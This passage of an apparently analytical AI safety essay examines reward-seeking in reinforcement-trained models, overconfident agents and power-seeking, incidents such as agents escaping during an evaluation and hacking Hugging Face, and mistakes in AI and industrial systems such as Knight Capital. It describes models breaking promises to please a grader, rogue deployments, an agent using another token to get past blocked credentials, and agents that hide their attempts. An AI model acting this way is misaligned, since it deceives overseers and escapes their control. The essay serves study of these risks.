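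Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than a model's determined pursuit of a goal it wasn't trained to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that, in models from 2025 on tasks with known answers, errors in long runs varied more from one attempt to the next.

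### When the reward is wrong

The conclusion also has an important exception. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the gap between what the model does on average and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Greater capability should shrink the first gap but has no effect on the second.

Suppose a developer wants an agent to free 50 gigabytes, but the training reward keeps rising until the agent has freed 80. A weak agent frees 70 on average, 20 more than the developer wanted. A stronger agent frees 80 every time, so it earns the full reward with no variance but overshoots the developer's target by 30. Hägele and colleagues believe that their own tasks had no serious fault of this kind. Where the reward is badly specified, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve.

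Developers train most leading models with *reinforcement learning*, in which an automated *grader* scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what the developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing a model's beliefs about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to its supervisor. Training the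 beliefs into the model has an advantage over stating them in the instructions, as AISI did with its edits to the summary, because a model may disbelieve what it reads or take it as a sign that someone is testing it.

The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewards honesty | Difference |
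|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was far more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted, and it often made this choice explicit in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues found a similar but weaker trend in 14 programming tests involving disagreements about harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, which makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

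The promise-breaking figures also show a weakness in error-incoherence. If each broken promise counts as a failure and every run has the same chance *p* of one, error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. For the later model, that is 0.13 when it believes that the grader rewards finishing and 0.91 when it believes that the grader rewards honesty. Yet the model seems to be following the same strategy in both cases, doing what the grader likes. Someone who tested only the copy that believes the grader rewards honesty would see what looked like rare, random lapses in an honest model.

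These results call for caution because they come from unfinished versions of one model, and the strength of the trend varied from test to test. The documents may also have drawn attention to honesty in general, since the earlier version broke fewer promises after reading either set. Some models recognise the conflict between grader and user as a test and side with the user for that reason, which would hide the effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a small attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, in which the effect did not appear. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce a model that follows its grader, and it would be useful to know what was different about o3's training.

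### How a habit spreads

Part of the answer may be how common a behaviour is when reinforcement learning begins. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread. Under a common training method, each batch of attempts changes the weight of a behaviour by

Δθ = κη · π · *Ā*,

where π is the share of attempts that include the behaviour, *Ā* is how much better than average those attempts score, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. If attempts with the behaviour score *g* units above the others, they score (1 − π)*g* above the average of all attempts, so the change is proportional to π(1 − π)*g*.

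A behaviour found in 1% of attempts therefore spreads slowly at first. At 50% it spreads about 25 times as fast, because 0.5 × 0.5 is about 25 times 0.01 × 0.99. It slows down again as it approaches 100%. Across 318 training runs, a behaviour's starting frequency and reward advantage together were a better predictor of what would happen to it than starting frequency alone.

The quantity π(1 − π) is also the variance of a yes-or-no behaviour from run to run. Training therefore changes a behaviour fastest when that behaviour is most erratic, and continues until it is nearly universal or nearly gone. If the behaviour is a way of cheating that earns extra reward, π rises from 0.01 to nearly 1, and error-incoherence, 1 − π, falls from 0.99 to nearly 0. By this account, reinforcement learning turns random failures into systematic ones whenever those failures earn extra reward.

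Training may also reinforce traits that it doesn't reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Every response has a hidden quality, which alone determines its chance of earning a reward. Some responses also have a trait that tends to accompany quality but has no effect on the reward. The trait can still spread, because responses that have it are more likely to be rewarded. For example, if correct answers tended to be confidently worded, a grader that checked only correctness could still make a model's wording more confident. Hägele and colleagues expect models to consistently pursue goals that training rewarded, but not goals that it didn't. Hitchhiking could make something consistent even though training never rewarded it. However, the simulated policy is only a table of probabilities, and a trait in that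 table is very different from a goal.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Training may also favor strategies that apply widely. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely more on tracking the grader's preferences, because doing so scores well on many kinds of task.

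Training on more kinds of task could help general strategies spread. Suppose a developer has 10,000 practice attempts to use. If they are all at one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task gets 10,000 chances to improve. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds, each such trick gets only 100 chances, but a strategy that works on every kind still gets 10,000. These general strategies include working out what the grader rewards, but also arithmetic and careful checking, so variety can spread good habits as well as bad ones. Which habits spread most depends on how often the model already uses each one and how much extra reward it brings.

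### Two forecasts

Hägele and colleagues predict that variance will make up a growing share of the error as tasks get longer. If an agent fails the same week-long job ten times, it should fail in different ways. Stronger models should make fewer errors overall, but on the hardest tasks the remaining errors should still vary from run to run. An unwanted goal that training didn't reward should seldom recur across runs. Developers could then catch many failures by comparing several runs, at least if they do so before an agent does anything irreversible.

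If Højmark and colleagues are right, more reinforcement learning will make the failures that score well both more common and more consistent. Stronger models will be better at working out what a grader rewards, so they should follow it more closely. Comparing runs won't catch these failures, because the runs will all fail in the same way. Adding more training tasks may not help either, since a model that correctly guesses what each new grader rewards will still get full marks.

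The forecasts mostly concern different errors. Accurate graders give little reward for systematic failure, and the remaining mistakes may well be random. But if graders can be fooled, selection can favor the systematic errors that fool them. This is probably easiest on long, open-ended tasks, where a perfect result is hard to define. Hägele and colleagues couldn't test those tasks because their measure requires a known target.

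On such a job, a tester could easily mistake systematic failures for random ones. Suppose an agent has to speed up a large program, and the grader only measures how quickly the program passes its tests. In ten runs the agent cheats in ten different ways, perhaps storing the answers in advance in one run and altering the timer in another. All ten programs would get excellent scores but have almost nothing else in common, so the tester might put the failures down to chance. To check whether the tricks serve the same aim, the tester could convince the agent that the grader now detects and penalises cheating, run the job again, and see whether they all disappear.

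## Does incompetence make a dangerous goal safer?

An agent that has learned a bad goal may still be bad at pursuing it. The weaker-agent view holds that this makes the goal less dangerous, since an agent that fails at a disk clean-up will presumably fail at a power grab too. This argument is fairly convincing when the agent lacks the ability to do serious harm, but less so when it has some ability and overestimates it.

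### Agents that miss their opportunities

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the AI safety researcher Katja Grace (2022) questions whether future systems will pursue their goals thoroughly enough to be dangerous. Grace starts from the ideal of *utility maximisation*, which means always doing what the agent believes will lead to the best outcome by some fixed measure. Such an agent has a reason to want control of nearly everything that might help it. But no physical system can do all the necessary computing, so every real agent, including a person, is what Grace calls a *pseudo-agent*, which pushes towards a goal without fully maximising anything. A *weak pseudo-agent* is even less like a maximiser than a person is. It makes its goal much more likely in familiar conditions but doesn't look for new ways to achieve it.

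Grace imagines a machine that runs on a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could keep a house tidy for years without noticing that the house would stay tidier with nobody living in it. Buyers might even prefer such machines. Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

Whether this is reassuring depends on how hard the job is. A system can drive a car across town using only familiar methods. But to reliably do something nobody has managed before, such as preventing all diseases, a system has to find a new method, and many new methods involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes ordinary jobs harder. An AI that places advertisements well might win an election at first, but winning becomes harder once the other party has one too.

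This reply is right about systems that succeed. But a system can try to prevent all diseases and fail without finding any new method, so the reply doesn't establish how dangerous the failures are.

It is also easier now than in 2022 to check whether real agents stick to familiar methods. Mythos 5 used a strange method when it attacked a stranger's software project to complete a simulated exercise. It also argued badly about whether the stranger was real, so an agent can be inventive about its methods while badly confused about its situation.

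### Limited ability as a safeguard

For now, some of the safety of leading models seems to come from what they can't do. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing bad goals. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

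METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though the reviewers say the company's feedback changed none of their conclusions.

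If limited ability is the main protection, that protection may not last long. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that they could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make one highly robust. METR expected that within months agents could plausibly make such deployments substantially more robust. By June, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take people weeks. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

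Unreliability might protect people for longer than lack of skill does. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that today's agents are far more capable than they are reliable, and that this gap protects against a sudden AI takeover for now. Skorburg expects the gap to close. If a takeover needs 50 steps in a row to succeed, and each step independently has a 95% chance of success, the whole plan has about an 8% chance. At 99% per step the chance is 61%, and at 99.9% it is 95%. An improvement that users would barely notice on short tasks could therefore remove most of the protection.

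### Choosing the wrong crimes

An agent that misjudges its own abilities will also choose badly among the harmful things it could attempt. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) presents a simple model of this, in which an agent acquires resources by accepting contracts. The agent accepts a contract only if it expects to profit. An agent that judged its own abilities perfectly would be right to expect a profit on every contract it accepted, even if it could complete very few of those on offer.

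Barkan and colleagues set both the payment for success and the loss from failure at 1, and adjusted the mix of tasks so that each model could do half of them. If GPT-4.1 acted on its own estimates of its chances of success, it would accept every task and break even. Llama-3-70b, the least capable model in the test, would earn the most because it was less overconfident. If an agent needs profits to buy more computing power, overconfidence could stop it from growing.

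Relying on this has two problems. First, someone who knew how overconfident GPT-4.1 was could have it accept only contracts where it claimed at least a 97% chance of success, and it would then earn about 0.1 per contract. Second, the agent's profit is a poor measure of the harm it does. Suppose the contracts are 100 possible thefts. The self-aware agent attempts only the 50 it can carry out and succeeds at all of them. The overconfident agent attempts all 100 and also succeeds at 50. It may end up no richer after paying for its failures, but its victims lose just as much, and the 50 failed thefts may also do damage.

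### Do arguments for power-seeking need a rational agent?

The agent in this model takes whatever contracts come along. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence goes further, predicting that agents with many different goals will go looking for resources and power. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people often run together several versions of this idea. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

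- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as resources, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So Goal Realization doesn't imply Goal Pursuit, let alone the catastrophic version. Thorstad adds that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit assume an agent that optimises its goals, which real agents may not do. An incompetent agent might never see that power would help it, or might see this and not act.

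Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, makes the assumption of rationality explicit in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes. Suppose position A offers everything that position B offers, and more. The best option in A is then at least as good as the best option in B whatever the agent wants, and for some goals it is better. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should therefore think it more likely to choose A than B.

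The proof works only for an agent that will find and take the best option. A clumsy agent may do worse with more options. A delete command gave the photographer's agent more power, and the agent lost the photographs by using it. Because power helps an agent only if it can use that power well, even Goal Realization can fail for an agent like this.

But seeking power requires much less rationality than the proof assumes. People don't maximise expected utility, yet many seek power, sometimes for goals that it doesn't help. An agent has to believe that power would be useful and act on that belief, but the belief can be false.

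### Too much, too little or the wrong kind

Tarsney describes a choice that shows how a false belief might affect an agent. The agent can stay where it is or take a gamble, with a probability *q* of a bad outcome and 1 − *q* of a more powerful position. Suppose the powerful position is worth 1 to the agent, its present position 0.6 and the bad outcome 0. The gamble has an expected value of 1 − *q*, so the agent should take it if *q* is below 0.4.

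Poor calibration can lead to too much power-seeking or too little. An agent that puts the risk at 10% when it is really 98% will take the gamble and probably regret it, while one that puts the risk at 50% when it is really 10% will pass up a good opportunity. Most of the models in the experiments described earlier overestimated their chances, so too much power-seeking seems more likely.

Tarsney thinks that near-absolute power would tempt most utility maximisers that had a good chance of getting it. He is less sure about a world like today's, where even the most powerful can't hope for that much power and pursuing power is risky. In that world, he says, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting how agents will behave. But an overconfident agent overestimates its chances, so it might seek power in a world where a better-informed agent would not. Tarsney leaves to future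 research how likely agents are to seek power when they are unlikely to succeed and have a lot to lose if they fail.

The same overconfidence would make an agent neglect other kinds of power. Tarsney's framework also counts survival and information as power, because a destroyed agent has no options left and free information never removes options. But an overconfident agent thinks it has little to learn, just as the photographer's agent would have seen no point in opening the files. If it underestimates danger, it will also do too little to protect itself. It would therefore try to take control more often than a calibrated agent, with less preparation.

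An agent may also seek the wrong kind of power because it misunderstands what a resource is for. In Arghal and colleagues' grid, the model sometimes fetched a key when there was no door to open. Thorstad describes a stranger possibility while criticising a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The theorem implies, roughly, that for most ways of assigning rewards, the best course is to keep more options open. Shutdown leaves no options, so it is rarely the best course.

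Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, and where it can only do harmless things such as count sheep. Dreamland contains many options, so by the logic of the theorem most agents should go in. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that Dreamland is hardly different from shutdown, then counting options doesn't show that it would avoid shutdown either. A less sophisticated agent that mistook the number of its options for power could stay in Dreamland forever and do no harm. But one that collected passwords it had no use for would cause much more trouble.

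Even perfect reasoners can want different kinds of power. Tarsney points out that an agent that likes most outcomes mainly wants protection from the few it dislikes, while an agent that likes very few mainly wants the ability to bring those about. To predict what a flawed agent will seek, we need to know both its preferences and the mistakes it makes.

### Acting too soon

How much harm can an overconfident agent do if most of its attempts fail? Suppose a successful attempt does 1,000 units of harm to people and a failed one does 5. Two agents have the same bad goal and the same abilities. Each would lose four times as much from failure as it would gain from success, so each will act only if it thinks its chance of success is at least 80%.

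This year, neither ever has more than a 2% chance. The calibrated agent knows this and waits, so its expected harm for the year is 0. The overconfident agent mistakes 20 of these chances for good ones and tries every time. Each try does an expected

0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 5 = 24.9

units of harm, so 20 tries do about 498. (This assumes that the agent can succeed more than once. If it stops after its first success, the figure is about 414.)

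If people shut the agent down after its first try, the expected harm is only about 25. The table shows what happens in between.

| Chance of shutdown after each try | Expected number of tries | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 498 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 219 |
| 50% | 2 | 50 |
| 100% | 1 | 25 |

The calibrated agent looks harmless only because the year ended before its opportunity came. If it later gets an opportunity with an 80% chance of success, it will take it, and the expected harm will be 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 5 = 801. If it has more than about a 3% chance of ever getting that opportunity, it is more dangerous than an overconfident agent that people always stop after one try.

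If nobody stops the overconfident agent after its early failures, though, it will also take the 80% chance when it comes, just as the calibrated agent would. So overconfidence makes a bad goal safer only if people notice the early attempts and respond before a good opportunity arrives.

Mistaking a 2% chance for an 80% one is a bigger error than the experiments found. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, for example, Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. An agent with roughly that degree of overconfidence would wait until its true chance was about 22%. A single attempt would then do about 224 units of expected harm, even if people shut the agent down immediately afterwards. When people respond quickly, moderate overconfidence can therefore be worse than extreme overconfidence, which leads an agent to reveal itself while it has almost no chance of success.

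The result also depends on how much damage a failed attempt does. If a failure does 100 units of harm instead of 5, the expected harm is 118 units for one attempt with a 2% chance of success and 2,360 units for 20 attempts, most of it from failures.

### Threats and offers

People with bad intentions usually behave well because misbehaving isn't in their interest. Grace suggests that incentives could also restrain some AI systems with imperfect values, though probably fewer as AI systems become more capable. Incentives work less well on an agent that misjudges its chances of success.

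By the rule for risky attempts, the threat of losing *L* will deter an agent that hopes to gain *G*, and believes its chance of success is *p*, only if

*L* > *pG* / (1 − *p*).

With *G* = 1, an agent that correctly puts its chance of success at 20% will hold back if it would lose more than 0.25 by failing. If it wrongly puts its chance at 95%, the loss has to be more than 19, which is 76 times as large. If it is certain of success, no threatened loss will deter it. An underconfident agent is easier to deter, and might even hold back from something it could do.

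Overconfidence can also prevent a bargain. Suppose that an agent and the people who run a data centre both want control of it, that control is worth 100 to each side, and that the agent would lose 20 if it fought for control and failed. If its chance of winning is 10%, fighting is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8, so a well-informed agent should accept any offer. An agent that believes its chance is 90% values fighting at 88 and will refuse anything less. The people know that they would lose control only one time in ten, so they have no reason to offer 88 unless the fight would be very destructive. Without that risk, no deal is acceptable to both sides, even though each is being reasonable by its own estimates.

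Showing the agent its true odds could solve both problems if it believed them. But GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates after a run of failed contracts, and Mythos 5 seems to have explained away evidence that the person it was attacking was real.

### Failed attempts as warnings

A failed attempt can reveal a goal that a more patient agent would have kept hidden. Copies of the same model probably share that goal, so people can learn about thousands of agents from one agent's failure.

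In the best-known AI incident of summer 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that society can manage AI much as it has managed earlier technologies, note in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that such behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were incompetent at hiding their traces. The public reaction was fierce even though the harm was relatively small.

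But a warning is useful only if someone acts on it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, report that agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, large waves of online activity followed in June, and the hacking of other companies began in July. They write that OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and that the public learned only in August that the incidents had been much worse than OpenAI first suggested. If their account is right, the warning from the early escapes didn't prevent the later attacks, and outsiders had no chance to respond until afterwards.

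Yudkowsky and Soares might be expected to choose the gloomier reading, since their book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan are much less worried about extinction, but they agree that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

People have heeded some warnings. AISI restricted internet access in its hacking tests, and Railway made deletions by programs reversible. Both changes required little sacrifice and fixed a specific weakness. Slowing development would require much more. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before, although its chief executive had called for a slowdown. A company that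 develops quickly can still learn from its incidents, but it has less time to do so before the next model arrives.

In the same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that by mid-July Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. If experts can disagree about whether a system has crossed a threshold that its developer set in advance, they will probably also disagree about how to interpret a clumsy attack.

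People can also respond to a warning in a way that makes things worse. Suppose the developers of the overconfident agent take its 20 failed attempts for honest mistakes and train it to estimate its chances better, much as Hathidara did with the household agent. The failed attempts would stop. But if the training left the goal unchanged, the overconfident agent would become the calibrated one, which does nothing this year and acts once it has an 80% chance of success.

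Removing every agent that makes a failed attempt is safer, but it has a similar limitation. Suppose that out of 100 models, 90 are harmless, nine have a bad goal and are overconfident, and one has a bad goal and is patient. Removing the nine after their failed attempts cuts the share of models with a bad goal from 10% to about 1%. That is a large improvement, but a year without incidents afterwards wouldn't show that the patient model was gone.

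## Could honest mistakes cause a catastrophe?

An agent can do harm without having a bad goal. The photographer's agent was only trying to free disk space. Researchers at Google DeepMind accept that AI systems will make honest mistakes, but they doubt these are likely to cause a catastrophe and have argued for putting effort elsewhere.

### The case for setting mistakes aside

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out a plan for preventing severe harm, by which they mean incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Here it means a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.) They divide the dangers into four areas:

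- *Misuse*: a person deliberately uses the AI to cause harm.
- *Misalignment*: the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend.
- *Mistakes*: the AI causes harm without knowing that it will.
- *Structural risks*: harm comes from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no single one is at fault.

Their example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid, doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and overloads the line until it burns out. They argue in four steps that such mistakes are unlikely to cause severe harm:

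1. A mistake has no adversary behind it.
2. Without an adversary, ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can greatly reduce the risk, and it should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones.
3. These practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely.
4. Severe harm from AI mistakes should therefore be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment.

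On this basis, they leave mistakes out of the rest of the plan, but first they name four ways to reduce the risk. Developers can make AI more capable and keep it out of situations with extreme stakes. They can use "shields", which check that an action is safe before the system carries it out, as one system for cooling data centres has done. They can also deploy AI in stages, raising the stakes only as they find and fix problems, as the makers of self-driving cars do.

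Shah and colleagues also concede that severe harm is a very high bar, which is partly why human mistakes rarely reach it.

### What counts as a mistake?

"Mistake" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, because Shah and colleagues use a very broad notion of what an AI knows. If the cause of the harm lies in the system or its training, they count the harm as misalignment, even if the system couldn't put that cause into words. For example, they call a trading system misaligned if its training rewarded undetected fraud and it came to "honestly believe" that its trades were legitimate. By the same standard, Mythos 5 was misaligned if its training had taught it to convince itself that the maintainer was fictional.

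The remaining harm comes mostly from facts the AI didn't have. The photographer's agent didn't know where the originals were, so its deletion was probably a mistake. But its overconfidence about folder names came from its training, and someone could reasonably call that misalignment. So even if mistakes in this narrow sense rarely cause severe harm, it doesn't follow that false beliefs rarely do.

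A mistake must also come from a sequence of outputs short enough that the surrounding society stays roughly the same in the meantime. If the cause lasts so long that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it, the harm counts as a structural risk under the fuller definition, and the plan also leaves out structural risks.

Suppose an agent manages a region's reservoirs for three years with a wrong model of how quickly they refill. It releases a little too much water every day, each release looks sensible, and in the third dry summer the water runs out. There was plenty of time to correct the error, but only if someone noticed it. This harm didn't come from a short sequence of actions, and it isn't clearly structural either. The plan's summary limits structural risks to harms that better control of one system wouldn't have prevented, and better control of this agent would have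 prevented the shortage. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas don't cover everything, but their reassurance about mistakes doesn't apply to a long series of mistakes like this one.

### Does it help that there is no adversary?

Unlike a worn bolt, an agent with a false belief might look for a way around a safety barrier, because it may treat the barrier as an obstacle to finishing its task. When mismatched credentials blocked the PocketOS agent, it found a token somewhere else. A mistaken agent can therefore test safeguards in some of the ways an attacker would, without meaning any harm.

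Shah and colleagues reply that where attacks are plausible, defences should already be strong enough to stop an adversary, so they should stop honest mistakes too. This is convincing when the defence keeps everyone out, but less so when people have given the agent access. An agent that runs a power grid needs permission to switch lines off, so no password will stop it from switching off the wrong one. A monitor that looks for signs of deception won't help either, since an honest agent shows none.

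But some of their proposals for misaligned AI would help. They suggest treating the AI as an untrusted insider, with limited access and close monitoring. That should also catch many honest mistakes, provided people apply it even to agents they have come to trust.

### Normal accidents

Safety engineering may also have limits. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He developed the idea after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

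Two features make a system prone to such accidents. One is *interactive complexity*, meaning the system's parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. The other is *tight coupling*, meaning a change in one part rapidly affects others. When a system has both, small failures can combine and spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow concluded that people should abandon, shrink or completely redesign the systems of this kind that could kill the most people.

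More safeguards don't necessarily help, because each one adds complexity. In 1966, part of a reactor core in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant.

The safety engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson recount that accident in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) and agree with Perrow about redundancy, the use of several safeguards in case one fails. But they think he is too pessimistic, because he considers only redundancy, which is one of the least effective remedies. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen the coupling. For example, air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that they can correct an error before it matters. Engineers can also limit the damage without predicting its cause, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats.

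This supports the claim that safety engineering works. But Dulac and colleagues point out that people build tightly coupled systems because they often do more and run more efficiently. Loosening the coupling means giving up some of that capability and efficiency.

More capable AI may not be enough to prevent accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, points out that many accidents happen even though everything in the system works as intended. Two competent agents could cause an accident together even if each made a sensible decision.

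Not every agent works in a system like this. Deleting the photographer's folder, for example, didn't affect any other laptop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the fair point that anyone applying Perrow's theory to a particular use of AI has to explain which interactions worry them.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Financial markets are an obvious place where an honest mistake could cause a catastrophe. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a software fault, according to the US financial regulator's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013). The program was not an AI agent, but the accident shows what can happen when a machine acts on incorrect information faster than people can follow.

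Knight used a program called a router to break customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the switch for turning on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the software, and nobody checked.

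On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but staff didn't generally read messages of that type. When the market opened at 9:30, orders reaching the eighth server turned on Power Peg, which never stopped because it had no working counter. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to the router.

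Knight's engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working. Those servers began running Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It eventually lost more than $10 million for each minute of the error.

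The accident fits Perrow's theory well. The old function, the moved counter, the reused switch and the missed server were each harmless alone. The orders went out faster than anyone could understand them, and the attempted repair made things worse.

But Dulac and colleagues could fairly cite the Knight case as support too, because simple precautions would have prevented it. According to the SEC, a written procedure requiring someone to double-check the installation could have prevented the failure. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that would stop the trading. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when it accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and it responded with fixes for that particular problem.

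Shah and colleagues expect safety engineering practices to keep AI mistakes under control "as long as we continue to apply these to AI systems". Knight was a large firm with its own money at stake and a legal duty to have such controls, and it still didn't apply them.

The accident also fell far short of severe harm. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10%, and some investors paid more or received less than they should have, but Knight bore most of the damage.

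### What is different about agents?

Agents can act as quickly as Knight's router and in many more ways. PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds. Requiring human approval would slow an agent down. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey in which 68% of the people deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a human stepped in. This limit is useful against mistakes that take many steps, but PocketOS's agent deleted the volume with a single request.

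An agent's mistakes also depend on what its tools let it do. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 publicly available tools that developers made for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them used the Model Context Protocol, the most common open standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein used a language model to sort the tools into tools for reading information, tools for reasoning and *action tools*, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment.

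About 36% of the tools, or roughly 64,000, were action tools. People downloaded these far more often than the others, and the action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. The number of software packages that let agents make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Most action tools support work with moderate stakes, such as administering computer systems. In medicine, the public tools help with tasks like processing images, but not with authorising prescriptions. Downloads are also only a rough guide to use, because Stein could match only about a fifth of the packages to download figures, and someone who downloads a tool may try it just once. But the data exclude companies' private tools, which could include the most powerful ones.

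This growth weakens the case for relying on better AI to reduce mistakes. Suppose developers make agents a tenth as likely to cause a serious accident on each task. If people respond by giving agents a hundred times as many tasks where a serious accident is possible, there will be ten times as many serious accidents.

### When every check makes the same error

Having several AI models check each dangerous action can catch more mistakes. Suppose three models each miss 1% of bad actions. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three miss a given bad action is 0.01³, or one in a million. If the models are identical and always miss the same actions, together they still miss 1%, or 10,000 in a million.

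Real models fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers miss the same thing. If each misses a share *p*, it becomes

both miss = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With *p* = 0.01 and ρ = 0.3, both miss 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099, or about 0.31%. An independent second checker would have cut the misses by a factor of 100, but this one cuts them by a factor of about three.

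A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models on true and false claims, using probes to read each model's judgement from its activations. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But both models accepted a false claim almost as often in mixed pairs (8.9%) as in same-family pairs (9.8%). With another type of probe, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

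These models made so many errors that many overlapped by chance. If each model missed only 1% of bad actions, nearly all the shared misses would come from the correlation between their errors, and lowering it from 0.36 to 0.26 would prevent about a quarter of them. Even then, the pair would miss about 27 times as many bad actions as two independent checkers.

Other studies also found that models tend to fail together:

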